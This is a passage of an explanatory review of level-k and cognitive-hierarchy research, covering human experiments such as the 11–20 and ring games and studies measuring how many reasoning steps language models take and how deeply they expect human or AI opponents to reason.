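In the model, a player's behaviour can therefore change in two separate ways. Higher stakes raise v and can lead her to reason through more steps against the same opponent. News about the opponent changes b, but affects her choice only as far as K allows. K depends on the stakes and is not a fixed capacity, so a player who stops at two steps for a small prize might reason through four for a large one.

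Arad and Rubinstein tested a simpler explanation. People might stop at 17 in the 11–20 game because each further step gives up one more certain shekel. In a second version, every request from 11 to 19 guaranteed the same 17 shekels, plus the usual bonus for undercutting the other player by one. The 53 students did not go deeper. Forty percent chose 19, 21 percent chose 18 and only 9 percent chose 17. In a third version, a player who asked for 20 could also win the bonus if the other asked for 11. That made 20 more attractive, and 47 percent of 72 students asked for 19. Those who chose 19 seem to have expected more people to ask for 20 and undercut them by one.

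Each step of reasoning also takes very little effort in this game, because it only subtracts 1 from the last answer. Arad and Rubinstein conclude that people stop because they do not expect others to take more than two steps. They suggest that this may come from a limit in ordinary language, since most people lose track of a sentence about what Ann thinks Bob thinks Ann thinks Bob thinks she is doing. But they also note that a player can work out the answer step by step without holding such a sentence in mind.

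Practice doesn't seem to make people reason much more deeply. In *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, Lindner and Sutter found little change when people played repeatedly. Under time pressure, people's choices moved closer to equilibrium, perhaps by coincidence. Equilibrium play includes many requests for 15 and 16, so hurried people who care less about asking for a high number can appear to reason more deeply than people who take their time.

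People with higher cognitive ability tend to reason more deeply about each other, though less consistently than one might expect. In a version of the guessing game, Burnham and colleagues (2009) found that high scorers on a 20-minute cognitive test guessed much closer to equilibrium than low scorers, who averaged close to 50. Gill and Prowse (2016) also found a link between ability and level in guessing games, and players in their study changed their strategies when told how their opponents had scored on a cognitive test. Ability can therefore affect depth in two ways, through what a player can work out and through what others expect of her.

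Chen and colleagues used a three-question test in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Each extra correct answer was associated with about half a level more reasoning in guessing games and a quarter to a third of a level more in ring games. Short-term memory made no detectable difference. Georganas and colleagues gave their players five tests, including this one, but the scores generally did not predict the players' levels.

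### Limited ability or doubts about others

A player who is certain that her opponent is irrational won't take the next step in Kneeland's chain, but she may still be able to reason about what he believes. Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland (2018) therefore distinguish how far someone reasons about others' rationality from how far she can reason about others at all. For example, if Ann believes that Bob always copies whatever he expects her to do, she doesn't think he is rational, but to predict his move she still has to work out what he expects. According to Chen and colleagues, this analysis indicates that some of the people who did not play the equilibrium in Kneeland's ring games were capable reasoners who used a different theory of how others behave.

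Other experiments find real limits. Chen and colleagues describe three:

- Jin (2021) let people play the ring game in sequence as well as simultaneously, and concluded that ability limited about half of those who had stopped at the second or third order of rationality.
- Alaoui and colleagues (2020) explained the equilibrium strategy to players, who then moved to higher levels. Some of them had evidently not worked it out before.
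- Bosch-Rosa and Meissner (2020) had each person play both sides of a two-person guessing game and collect both payoffs. The best answer is 0 and 0, and nobody can miss it by doubting the opponent, yet 69 percent did miss it.

Chen and colleagues had 293 students in Taiwan play ring games and two-person guessing games against computers. They told the students that the computers try to earn as much as possible, believe that every participant does too, and believe that every participant believes this of the computers. For comparison, the students also played against choices that other students had made earlier. In both cases, the students' choices didn't affect anyone else's payment, so kindness and spite played no part.

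In the guessing games, 30 percent of students reached the fourth order of rationality against the computers, compared with 16 percent against other students' choices. Across both kinds of game, 85 percent did at least as well against the computers as against other students. So part of the shallow reasoning came from low expectations of other people. But when Chen and colleagues took each student's lower result from the two kinds of game, about 70 percent still fell short of the third order against the computers. Some of these students may not have understood or trusted the description of the computers, so the figure probably overstates the limits on their ability. But such confusion or distrust is unlikely to explain most of the shortfall, because many people also fail when they play against themselves.

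### Whether a person has a level at all

Georganas and colleagues raise a more basic objection. If depth is a property of a person, her level in one game should help predict her level in another. They had 116 students at Ohio State University play six of Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games and four "undercutting" games, where a player wins $10 mainly by choosing exactly one less than the opponent. They compared how often a student showed the same level in two games with how often this would happen by chance. Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison in their own experiment.

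| Study | Games compared | Same level | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georganas and colleagues | Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| Georganas and colleagues | Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| Georganas and colleagues | Undercutting and guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | Ring and guessing games, against students' choices | 41.3% | 40.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Ring and guessing games, against rational computers | 38.2% | 32.8% |

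People's levels were fairly stable among the undercutting games and close to random elsewhere. Their rankings relative to each other were no more stable. If Ann showed a higher level than Bob in the undercutting games, she was slightly more likely to show a lower one in the guessing games. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) also warn that the choice of game can affect the measured order of rationality, and they found a correlation of only 0.10 between ring games and guessing games.

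Georganas and colleagues suspect that level-k reasoning is one of several rules of thumb, and that people use it in some games but not others. In one test they changed a guessing game so that one choice was best whatever the opponent did. Very few people chose it, so most were apparently not looking for a best response. The statistical method used to assign players to levels can also produce levels where there are none. For someone who expects her opponent to guess at random, many choices are almost equally good, so a wide range of guesses counts as level 1. Even if the guesses were random numbers, level 1 would usually come out as the most common type.

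Defenders of levels can point to Stahl and Wilson, who reported that 35 of their 48 players were stable across games. But their test was lenient, because they counted a player as stable if her later choices gave even a 15 percent probability to her earlier type. A better reply is that the experiments prepared players differently. Only 14 percent of the guesses in Georganas and colleagues' experiment matched a level's prediction exactly, against 49 percent in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's, where everybody had first passed the test on best responses. Georganas and colleagues think this difference in preparation is the likely cause. This reply may save the model for people who understand the task, but it implies that many people do not play this way unprompted. Agranov and colleagues add that if nearly half of players choose more or less at random, their apparent levels will inevitably vary between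 games.

Chen and colleagues argue that levels look unstable because people's beliefs about their opponents change from game to game, and that holding those beliefs constant should reveal a steadier ability. Their results give this only modest support. Against rational computers, 38.2 percent of students kept the same level, 5 points more than expected by chance (p = 0.058). Of the 112 students who did so, 106 were at the first or the fourth order, and none were at the third. So the experiment can identify people who solve both kinds of game and people who barely start on either, but it provides little evidence about anyone in between.

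### Reading depth in other kinds of agent

People, like any other agents that form expectations about their opponents, may be able to reason more deeply than their choices show. A choice shows the minimum depth an agent is capable of only if the agent reached it by reasoning, rather than by a lucky guess or by remembering the answer.

The designs of these experiments apply to AI agents better than their numerical results do. People usually reason one to three steps, partly because of what they expect of other people, so an agent with the same ability but different expectations could stop at a different depth. Researchers can tell an agent that its opponents are fully rational, or let it play both sides, and see whether it reasons more steps. They can also pair it with opponents that choose at random. If it fails to take even one step against them, that failure can't be a sensible response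 to shallow play.

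## How many steps language models can carry out

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents, learn from enormous amounts of text. Researchers have tested them on many of the games that economists use to study people, but two problems make the scores hard to interpret.

The models' training data probably includes explanations of these games. Decades of papers and textbooks explain the two-thirds guessing game, often with each step of the reasoning from 50 down towards 0, so a model can give a deep reasoner's answer from memory. Researchers can check for this by altering the game. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, cite two such checks. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), Nie and colleagues replaced well-known games with randomly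 generated payoff tables, and the models did much worse. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Georgousis and colleagues changed the payoffs of familiar games so that the equilibrium moved, and models kept playing the textbook strategy.

The other problem is that different depths of reasoning often lead to the same action. Suppose two players are dividing ten books. Each claims a number of books and receives them only if the two claims add up to ten or less. If a level-0 player claims seven, a level-1 player claims the remaining three. A level-2 player expects a claim of three and so claims seven, just like the level-0 player. Zhang and Sarkar show that a simplified version of a negotiation game used in an earlier test of language models has this problem.

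### One action for each depth

A game can therefore measure depth up to some level K only if every level from 0 to K has its own action:

a(j) ≠ a(k) whenever 0 ≤ j < k ≤ K.

Zhang and Sarkar call this level-K distinguishability. Every game with a finite number of actions eventually fails the condition, because the sequence of best responses must repeat an action. In a game with only two actions, for example, three levels can't each have a different action.

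A new game that combines the 11–20 game with Kneeland's ring meets the condition up to level 9. Five players sit in a circle. Each asks for a whole number from 1 to 20 and receives that amount. A player gets a bonus of 10 for asking for exactly 3 less than her left-hand neighbour, and a bonus of 3 for asking for exactly 7 more than her right-hand neighbour. A level-k player expects both neighbours to be at level k − 1.

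- At level 0, a player asks for 20, the largest amount.
- At level 1, she expects her neighbours to ask for 20. Asking for 17 earns 27, which beats a plain 20.
- At level 2 she asks for 14, which earns 24, and at level 3 for 11, which earns 21.
- At level 4, she expects requests of 11. Undercutting again with 8 would earn only 18, and asking for 20 would earn 20. But 18 is exactly 7 more than 11, so it earns 21, and she asks for that.
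- At levels 5 to 9, the same comparisons lead to 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. Level 10 returns to 20.

The full sequence of requests is 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13. The game is new, and an obvious shortcut fails on it. The first few requests fall by 3, but a model that kept subtracting 3 would answer 8, 5 and 2 at levels 4 to 6, where the correct answers are 18, 15 and 12.

Zhang and Sarkar also adapted three existing games for two players:

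- In the modified 11–20 game, players ask for 50 to 70, with a bonus of 24 for asking exactly 2 less than the other player and 8 for asking exactly 1 less. The sequence is 70, 68, 66 and so on down to 50.
- In the all-pay auction, players bid 0 to 10 for a prize of 12, and both pay their bids, win or lose. A tie gives each of them 6. The sequence is 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10.
- In the Nash demand game, players each demand 1 to 20 from a prize of 20. If the demands fit within the prize, both players receive them. If not, the lower demand earns 80 percent of its amount and the higher one earns nothing. The sequence runs from 20 down to 11 in steps of 1, and then drops to 9.

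In these three games, a model that works out the first step and repeats it will get nearly every level right, so a correct answer at level 8 doesn't prove that the model carried out eight steps.

### When the opponent's level is stated

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. All four were available by August 2026 and were weaker than the strongest models of December 2026. In one version of the test, they told the model how deeply its opponent reasons. Opponents ranged from level 0 to level 9, so the correct replies took one to ten steps. Because the model does not have to guess its opponent's level, this version tests how many steps it can carry out rather than how many it chooses to. Each model faced each opponent 20 times in every game.

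| Model | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0% | 92.5% | 83.5% | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5% | 91.0% | 86.5% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5% | 87.5% | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0% | 54.0% | 49.0% | 41.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, within one step | 99.0% | 100.0% | 91.0% | 97.8% |

A random choice would be right between 5 and 9 percent of the time. Gemma became less reliable at nine and ten steps, but Qwen and DeepSeek showed no clear limit within the range of the test. (The ring figures leave out ten-step replies, because the correct answer there is 20, which is also the level-0 answer.)

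Sonnet's scores look like those of a much shallower reasoner, but from five steps onwards it usually stopped only one step short. Zhang and Sarkar examined its chains of thought, the text a model writes before it answers, and found that the individual best responses were correct but the chains were too short. Against a level-5 opponent in the modified 11–20 game, for example, the full chain is 70, 68, 66, 64, 62, 60, and the right answer is 58. A chain that ends at 62 leads to an answer of 60.

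The wording of the task may explain this. Zhang and Sarkar described opponents at levels 0 to 3 in words, such as "a deeply strategic thinker" who assumes that you are moderately sophisticated. From level 4, they gave the level as a number and explained how the levels work. Sonnet's shortfall began exactly where the wording changed, so the study can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the higher levels. But Sonnet stayed about one step short as the target rose from five steps to ten. A model running out of capacity would presumably fall further behind, so this looks more like a mistake in counting.

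Zhang and Sarkar also checked whether the models acted on the reasoning they wrote down. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, read each chain of thought without seeing the final answer and extracted the action the player expected from its opponent. The answer was nearly always one step beyond that expectation, as it should be if the player acted on its reasoning. They could compare the two only when both the expected action and the answer matched a level, which leaves out some of the more confused trials, so the true agreement is probably a little lower. The agreement also doesn't prove that the written reasoning produced the answer.

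Ten steps is far more than the one to three people typically take, but the comparison is unfair to people because the players in Nagel's and Arad and Rubinstein's experiments also had to guess how deeply the others would reason. Still, the results show that a shallow choice by one of these models does not necessarily mean it cannot follow a long chain of reasoning.

### When the level has to be inferred

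In practice, agents are rarely told each other's level. In a second version of the test, Zhang and Sarkar removed the description and let the model look up 30 of its opponent's past actions. They generated these actions by quantal response, so the opponent chose its best action most often but sometimes chose others. With the two larger of the three amounts of noise they used, accuracy was poor and the models' stated expectations no longer matched their actions. With the smallest, accuracy depended heavily on the game. It was still 80 to 91 percent in the modified 11–20 game, but fell to between 55 and 66 percent in the ring, between 10 and 18 percent in the auction and under 3 percent in the Nash demand game.

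Much of this fall may come from the scoring rather than from a serious weakness in inferring how others think. Zhang and Sarkar counted an answer as correct only if it was the best response to an opponent who always plays the exact action for its level, but the opponents in the record did not always do so. The next table shows what different answers would earn on average against a level-5 opponent with the smallest amount of noise, calculated from the study's own noise formula.

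| Game | Opponent's usual action, and how often | Answer counted as correct, and what it earns | Most profitable answer, and what it earns | Models' accuracy over all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 60 (93%) | 58 (80.4) | 58 (80.4) | 80.5–90.5% |
| Ring | 15 (74%) | 12 (19.4) | 20 (20.0) | 55.0–65.6% |
| All-pay auction | 5 (63%) | 6 (3.0) | 7 (3.9) | 10.0–18.0% |
| Nash demand | 15 (49%) | 14 (5.5) | 12 (8.4) | 0.5–2.5% |

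The "correct" answer is also the most profitable one only in the modified 11–20 game. In the Nash demand game, the opponent demands 15 only about half the time and usually asks for less when it deviates. A demand of 14 then often earns nothing, and 12 is much safer. A model that demanded 12 for this reason would score zero, because 12 is not the "correct" answer.

The pattern of misses fits this explanation. In the auction, 78 to 90 percent of answers were within one step of the "correct" bid, as they would be if the models sensibly bid one higher. In the Nash demand game, hardly any were that close, as would happen if the models demanded two less. Zhang and Sarkar have released the logs, so others can check what the models chose.

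Two of the other failures they report may also have been sensible choices. In the modified 11–20 game, the ten-step reply is to request 50. The models asked for 70 instead in 64 of 80 trials, although they had identified the opponent's usual action almost exactly. But with this much noise, asking for 50 earns about 68 on average, while asking for 70 guarantees 70. When the record came from a level-0 opponent, which here chose at random, the models went several steps past the level-1 answer. In the auction, the level-1 bid is 1, but the best bid against random bids is 10.

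So the drop in accuracy is weak evidence about depth. Models may be weighing a noisy record instead of assuming that the opponent always does the same thing. That is a reasonable way to play, but it makes the number of steps a model took harder to determine.

Zhang and Sarkar also looked at whether models wrote about the opponent's reasoning when nothing in the prompt suggested that the opponent had any. A model might remark, for example, that the opponent probably expects it to choose 60. All four models were more accurate in trials with such remarks.

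| Model | Accuracy without such remarks | Accuracy with them | Share of trials that had them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 10% | 21% | 66% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16% | 21% | 39% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 12% | 30% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 40% | 6% |

They take this as a sign that thinking explicitly about the opponent's beliefs helps, but it is only a correlation. A record with a clear pattern may prompt the remark and also make the question easier. The relationship does not hold across models. Sonnet made such remarks least often but had the highest overall accuracy, about 21 percent against 17 or 18 percent for the others. The scoring problem also affects accuracy in this version.

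### Estimates from familiar games

Earlier studies mostly estimated depth from games that economists already use. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) compared three standard models with three reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. Kader and Lee asked each model for 100 independent answers per game and fitted the cognitive hierarchy, in which tau is the average number of steps. The table gives their estimates of tau for four games. The bottom row shows their estimates for people, calculated using data from earlier experiments.

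| Player | Model date | Guessing game, 2/3 | Guessing game, 4/3 | Two-person guessing games | 11–20 game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.39 | 0.00 | not tested | 0.91 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2024 | 0.86 | 0.00 | not tested | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 2.87 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | September 2024 | 4.42 | 0.95 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | December 2024 | 2.46 | 0.00 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
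| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | May 2025 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| People | | 0.00 | 0.36 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

All six models are now far behind the frontier. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not play Costa-Gomes and Crawford's two-person games because they nearly always failed a preliminary test that asked for the best response to a known guess. This is a real limit on capacity, since a model that can't work out the best response when it is told the other player's guess can't carry out two steps of reasoning.

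Kader and Lee conclude that strategic reasoning emerged with the reasoning models, which often match or exceed people. The two-person games support this best, since they are less famous and distinguish the levels of reasoning well. Results in the other games are mixed. When the fraction in the guessing game changed from two thirds to four thirds, o1-preview's estimated level fell from 4.42 to 0.95 and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 4.00 to 0. The reasoning is the same except that the numbers rise. Kader and Lee suggest that the models had mostly seen versions in which the numbers fall, which would make the drop a sign of memorization. But people also score low with four thirds, and the rising version allows fewer steps, because the third step from 50 already passes 100.

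The estimates are fragile. Tau for people in the two-thirds game is 0, though almost half of the guesses in Nagel's experiment were close to one or two steps from 50. o1-preview got the study's highest estimate, 7.09, in the two-player version of the guessing game, where one step is enough to reach 0. In the 11–20 game, Kader and Lee treat requests of 15 or less as random, which is sensible for students who said they had guessed. But a player following the game's equilibrium would request 15 a quarter of the time, so a model that did this would lose credit for those requests.

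Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, ran a broader study in which 22 models from 2024 and early 2025 played 13 games 30 times each. A single model's estimated depth varied widely between games. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, scored 0.075 in one competitive game and 4.226 in one cooperation game, and o1-preview ranged from 0.069 to 4.741. These figures are inconsistent with depth being a fixed property of a model, though people's levels were also unstable from game to game.

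Part of the variation probably comes from the method. Jia and colleagues used a model in which players at higher levels also make fewer mistakes, so consistent choices raise the estimate even if they take little reasoning. Six of the 22 models scored exactly 4.225 in the same game, which suggests that this was the highest value the method could return there. The study's cooperation games also include versions of the stag hunt, where all levels above 0 choose alike, so answers to those games can't show four steps of reasoning.

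The same problem affects *CHBench*, a benchmark by Liu, Du and colleagues (2025). Six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, played 15 small games for 30 rounds each. Average levels ranged from 0.44 to 1.25, depending on the model and the estimation method. The researchers considered only a few levels because adding more hardly improved the fit, and levels 3 and 4 predicted almost identical play. They take this to mean that a few levels are enough to describe language models. It could equally mean that deeper levels are hard to distinguish in these games, since many of them offer only two or three actions.

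CHBench takes the opposite view to Zhang and Sarkar on contamination. Eleven of its games were randomly generated and four were classics such as the prisoner's dilemma. It argues that the classics are safe to include because each name covers a class of games with different payoffs, so training on the class does not reveal the answer to a particular example. This is true of exact answers, but the models that kept playing the textbook strategy after Georgousis and colleagues changed the payoffs were evidently recalling something about the class.

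### Working out the steps or remembering them

A language model might answer a new game correctly from a remembered habit instead of reasoning. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that models play this way, recognizing the kind of game they are in, playing at the level their training associates with it, and staying at that level whatever happens. The evidence comes from Qwen 2.5, a family of small models from 2024, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

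In the two-thirds guessing game, guesses generally fell as the models grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, but the largest model broke the pattern by answering 44.44 almost every time, however much randomness Teo allowed in its output. This is 100 × (2/3)², the highest guess left after two rounds of ruling out dominated guesses. It amounts to less than one step of reasoning if the starting guess is 50, or two steps if it is 100. The model may have begun the textbook argument for 0 and stopped partway through.

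Results from a smaller model are stronger evidence against real reasoning. The 3-billion-parameter version guessed about 0.91 when Teo stored its parameters with 4 bits each, 44.5 with 8 bits and 39.2 with 16. A guess of 0.91 is ten steps from 50, while the other two are less than one step away. Compressing a model doesn't plausibly make it reason ten times as deeply, so its guesses don't measure its depth of reasoning.

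Teo's other game is less informative about depth. Four players repeatedly decide how much of 20 tokens to put into a shared pot, and each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player. Keeping everything is the most profitable choice whatever the others do, so a player can find it without reasoning about them. People usually start by contributing around half and then give less, by 0.91 tokens a round in the data Teo used. The models' average contributions stayed flat or rose slightly at every model size. Yet when Teo told the largest model what the others would contribute on average, it adjusted its own contribution about as strongly as people do. It could respond to a stated belief about the others, but did not seem to revise that belief as the game went on. The steady contributions may reflect a cooperative habit from training, since Teo found that models trained to follow instructions contributed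 more at the start.

Teo limits the conclusion to models of this size and notes that larger ones do change their play in the last round of a game. The guessing results are good evidence that some small models retrieve an answer, but we can infer little from them about models that write out long chains of thought.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, tested a much more capable model, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, along with Qwen3-Plus. Fifty agents decide whether to join a project at an announced price. Each has a private value for the project and gains from every other agent that joins, so its choice depends on how many others it expects to join. In equilibrium, the number who join depends only on the current price, so Liu and colleagues presented the same six prices in different orders. If agents reason from the rules of the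 game, the order should not matter, but if they extend trends from earlier rounds, they should do better when prices move steadily in one direction.

The table shows how far GPT-5's agents were from equilibrium, in participants out of 50, when the gain from others joining was small.

| Order of the prices | No history | Three rounds of history |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Falling | 9.0 | 2.1 |
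| Jumping, from the extremes towards the middle | 15.9 | 7.3 |
| Jumping, from the middle towards the extremes | 17.2 | 3.3 |

Agents who faced each price separately were off by 6.7. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents are extrapolating, because history helps when prices follow a trend and the benefit mostly disappears when they jump. The third row fits that conclusion, but the fourth does not, because prices jumped there too and three rounds of history still halved the error compared with separate prices. The result was similar when agents gained more from others joining, with an error of 8.8 in the fourth ordering and 14.0 for separate prices.

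The column without history is a bigger problem. An agent that has seen no earlier prices can't react to their order, but the errors in that column range from 6.2 to 17.2. Something else must have differed between the runs, with as large an effect as the one under study. The equilibrium is also a doubtful standard for good reasoning here, because the agents without history were far from it. An agent that expected this of the others and learned from their past behaviour would be reasoning well, even though the equilibrium formula doesn't include history. The experiment tests how agents use a record of past play, not how many steps of reasoning they carry out.

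The ring game is better evidence that models compute their answers. Its rules were new and no constant step leads to the right answers, so the models are unlikely to have remembered them. Three of Zhang and Sarkar's four models still chose correctly in 71 to 87 percent of trials when they knew their opponents' level. But they had a lot of help from the instructions, which told them to think step by step as a rational game-theory player and, for deeper opponents, also explained how each level responds to the one below. A model that can carry out nine steps under those conditions may take far fewer when it has to decide for itself how much its opponent has thought.

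## How deeply language models expect others to reason

Several language models can follow nine or ten steps of reasoning when a prompt states how deeply their opponent reasons, but most stop much earlier when they have to judge that depth themselves. Researchers have studied these judgements mainly by having models play the guessing game with different descriptions of the other players.

### Stopping early

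Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, tested eight models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. They first confirmed that most of the models could find the best response to an opponent of a stated depth, even in an unfamiliar payoff table. They then ran 100 trials of the guessing game with each model without stating the opponent's depth. Six of the eight most often stopped at level 3 or 4, while o3-mini most often stopped at level 9 and Mistral Small 3.2 at level 1.

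Some models wrote out more steps than they used. A model might work its way down to 9.9 and then return to 14.8, reasoning that the others would probably not go that far. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went past its final answer and then returned to it in 37 percent of trials in its reasoning mode, and o3 did so in 21 percent. This is fairly direct evidence that the models chose a depth below their capacity, because they had already worked out the next step. But the models might have been reciting the extra steps from a textbook, and the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer.

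The exact levels are not very stable. In a second set of trials, again without a named opponent, Mistral's most common answer moved from level 1 to equilibrium, and DeepSeek-V3's moved from level 4 to equilibrium. The prompts in the first set asked for written reasoning, which may explain part of the difference, although Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli describe the effect of such requests as mild.

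### Changing the opponent

The second set also included prompts that named the opponent. The table shows each model's most common level, where "equilibrium" means the model went straight to the end of the chain.

| Model | No opponent named | Human | Language model | Expert | "Yourself" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 | 2 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| o3-mini | equilibrium | 2 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
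| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 3 | 2 | 4 | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | equilibrium |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| DeepSeek-V3 | equilibrium | 4 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3 | 3 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | equilibrium | 2 | equilibrium | 5 | equilibrium |

Five of the eight models played at level 2 against humans, and all eight played the equilibrium strategy against themselves. Their expectations differed most for other language models. Some reasoned that a language model probably plays one level above people because it learns from human writing, so the best response is to play one or two levels higher than against a human.

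In the 11–20 game, several models shifted towards requests of 15 to 20, the range that players use in equilibrium, when told that their opponent was an expert. But equilibrium in that game also requires players to randomize, since anyone who notices a fixed request can undercut it. The models kept making the same one or two requests, and raising the randomness setting of their output from 0.25 to 0.75 hardly changed this. They seem to have identified equilibrium as the right approach against an expert without being able to play it.

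### Twenty against humans, zero against machines

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, ran a larger version of the same test on 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kim used three prompts for the two-thirds game, identical except that the model was playing "against humans", "against other AI models" or "against AI models like you". Each model answered each prompt 50 times, giving 4,200 answers. The table shows median guesses for seven of the models.

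| Model | Humans | Other AI models | AI models "like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| o1 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kim classifies 21 of the 28 as distinguishing between opponents. Across those 21, the median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AI models. A guess of 20 is a little over two steps from 50, so these models placed people at about level 1. (The count of 21 is slightly strict. Gemini 2.0 Flash guessed 16 against humans and 10 against AIs, a clear difference, but Kim excluded it because its guess against models like itself was half a point higher than against other AIs.)

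Kim calls this behaviour self-awareness, and concludes that the models consider themselves more rational than other AIs, and other AIs more rational than humans. The results support a much narrower claim, that the models change their guesses depending on the type of opponent. Agranov and colleagues' undergraduates also guessed lower against graduate students than against each other, which is not usually taken as a sign of self-awareness. A model could produce the whole gap between 20 and 0 by associating humans with one idea from its training data, that people in this game tend to stop after a step or two, and machines with another, that perfectly rational players choose 0. This fits Teo's view that a model plays at whatever level it associates with the kind of game it is playing, if a game against machines counts as a different kind.

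The words "like you" come closer to testing whether a model has a view of itself, but they made little difference. The median guess didn't change for most of the 21 models, and the average of the medians fell by only 1.15 points. The effect is probably real, because 20 of the 21 had a lower mean guess with the "like you" prompt. But a model could guess lower without thinking highly of itself, since a player who expects everyone to reason exactly as she does should choose 0, the game's only equilibrium. Arguments that copies of an agent would cooperate with each other use the same symmetry.

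The prompt wording may have helped too. The opponents are "other AI models" in Kim's printed prompts but "advanced AI models" in the results section. If the models saw the second version, the word "advanced" gave them a strong hint about how the opponents would play.

### Would zero win against other models?

Kim's models never played each other, but the appendix lists each model's average guess against AIs, so we can estimate how they would have done. In a group with one of each of the 28 models, the average guess is 8.6 and the winning number is about 5.8. A player who guesses 0 can win only if nobody else guesses between 0 and about 11.5, and eight models have medians in that range. If every model plays its median, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wins with a guess of 5, and the thirteen models that guess 0 lose.

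Without the seven models that Kim classifies as not distinguishing between opponents, the average falls to 4.9 and the winning number to 3.3. If each model plays its median guess, zero still loses, and GPT-4, released in 2023, wins with a guess of 1.

Guessing 0 wins among the twelve models whose median guess against AIs was 0, though they share the prize. It stops being the best choice as soon as one weak player joins a large group. If 27 players guess 0 and GPT-3.5 Turbo guesses 50, the target is 1.2, so a player who switched from 0 to 1 would win the whole prize instead of a twenty-seventh of it.

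So it was wrong to expect equilibrium play from the AI models available in October 2025 as a group. That expectation is also partly self-fulfilling, because 0 becomes the right answer once nearly everyone expects it. This is why all eight of Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli's models were right to play 0 against themselves. Each model needed only to expect the same answer from its copies, even if they had all reproduced it from the same textbook.

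### Are the models right about people?

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models from 2024 play 16 versions of the guessing game that earlier researchers had run with people. Each prompt described the people in the original experiment as the model's opponents. The models mostly guessed lower than those people had, so Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models overestimate how sophisticated people are. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* goes further and reports that the models often play "too smart" and lose.

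A guess below the human average does not show this, because the winning number is a fraction of that average, and a model that predicts people perfectly will also guess well below it. The table below compares the models' average guesses with the winning number in the four large-group versions for which the study reports a human average.

| Opponents | Fraction | Human average | Winning number | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
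|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 16.9 | 14.7 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 42.1 |
| Undergraduates | 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 21.2 | 18.0 | 17.8 | 9.8 | 35.7 |
| First-year economics students | 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 23.7 | 22.6 | 22.8 | 13.5 | 41.8 |
| Audience at game theory conferences | 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 37.8 |

In the second row, where the winning number is 24.5, Gemini guessed far too low and GPT-4o only about 3 points too low. Against first-year economics students, three of the models guessed slightly too high. The four larger models most clearly overestimated the reasoning of game theorists, guessing between 2.7 and 7.4 against them when the theorists had averaged 19. Llama, a small model, guessed far too high in every row. The averages can also be misleading. Gemini's 13.4 in the first row looks almost perfect, but its guesses had a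 standard deviation of 19.5, so many of them were far from 13.4.

Kim's later models look better calibrated. Their median guess of 20 in the two-thirds game is close to the winning number against either group of students. They seem to have predicted people's guesses more accurately than each other's, perhaps because they could learn from decades of experiments on people.

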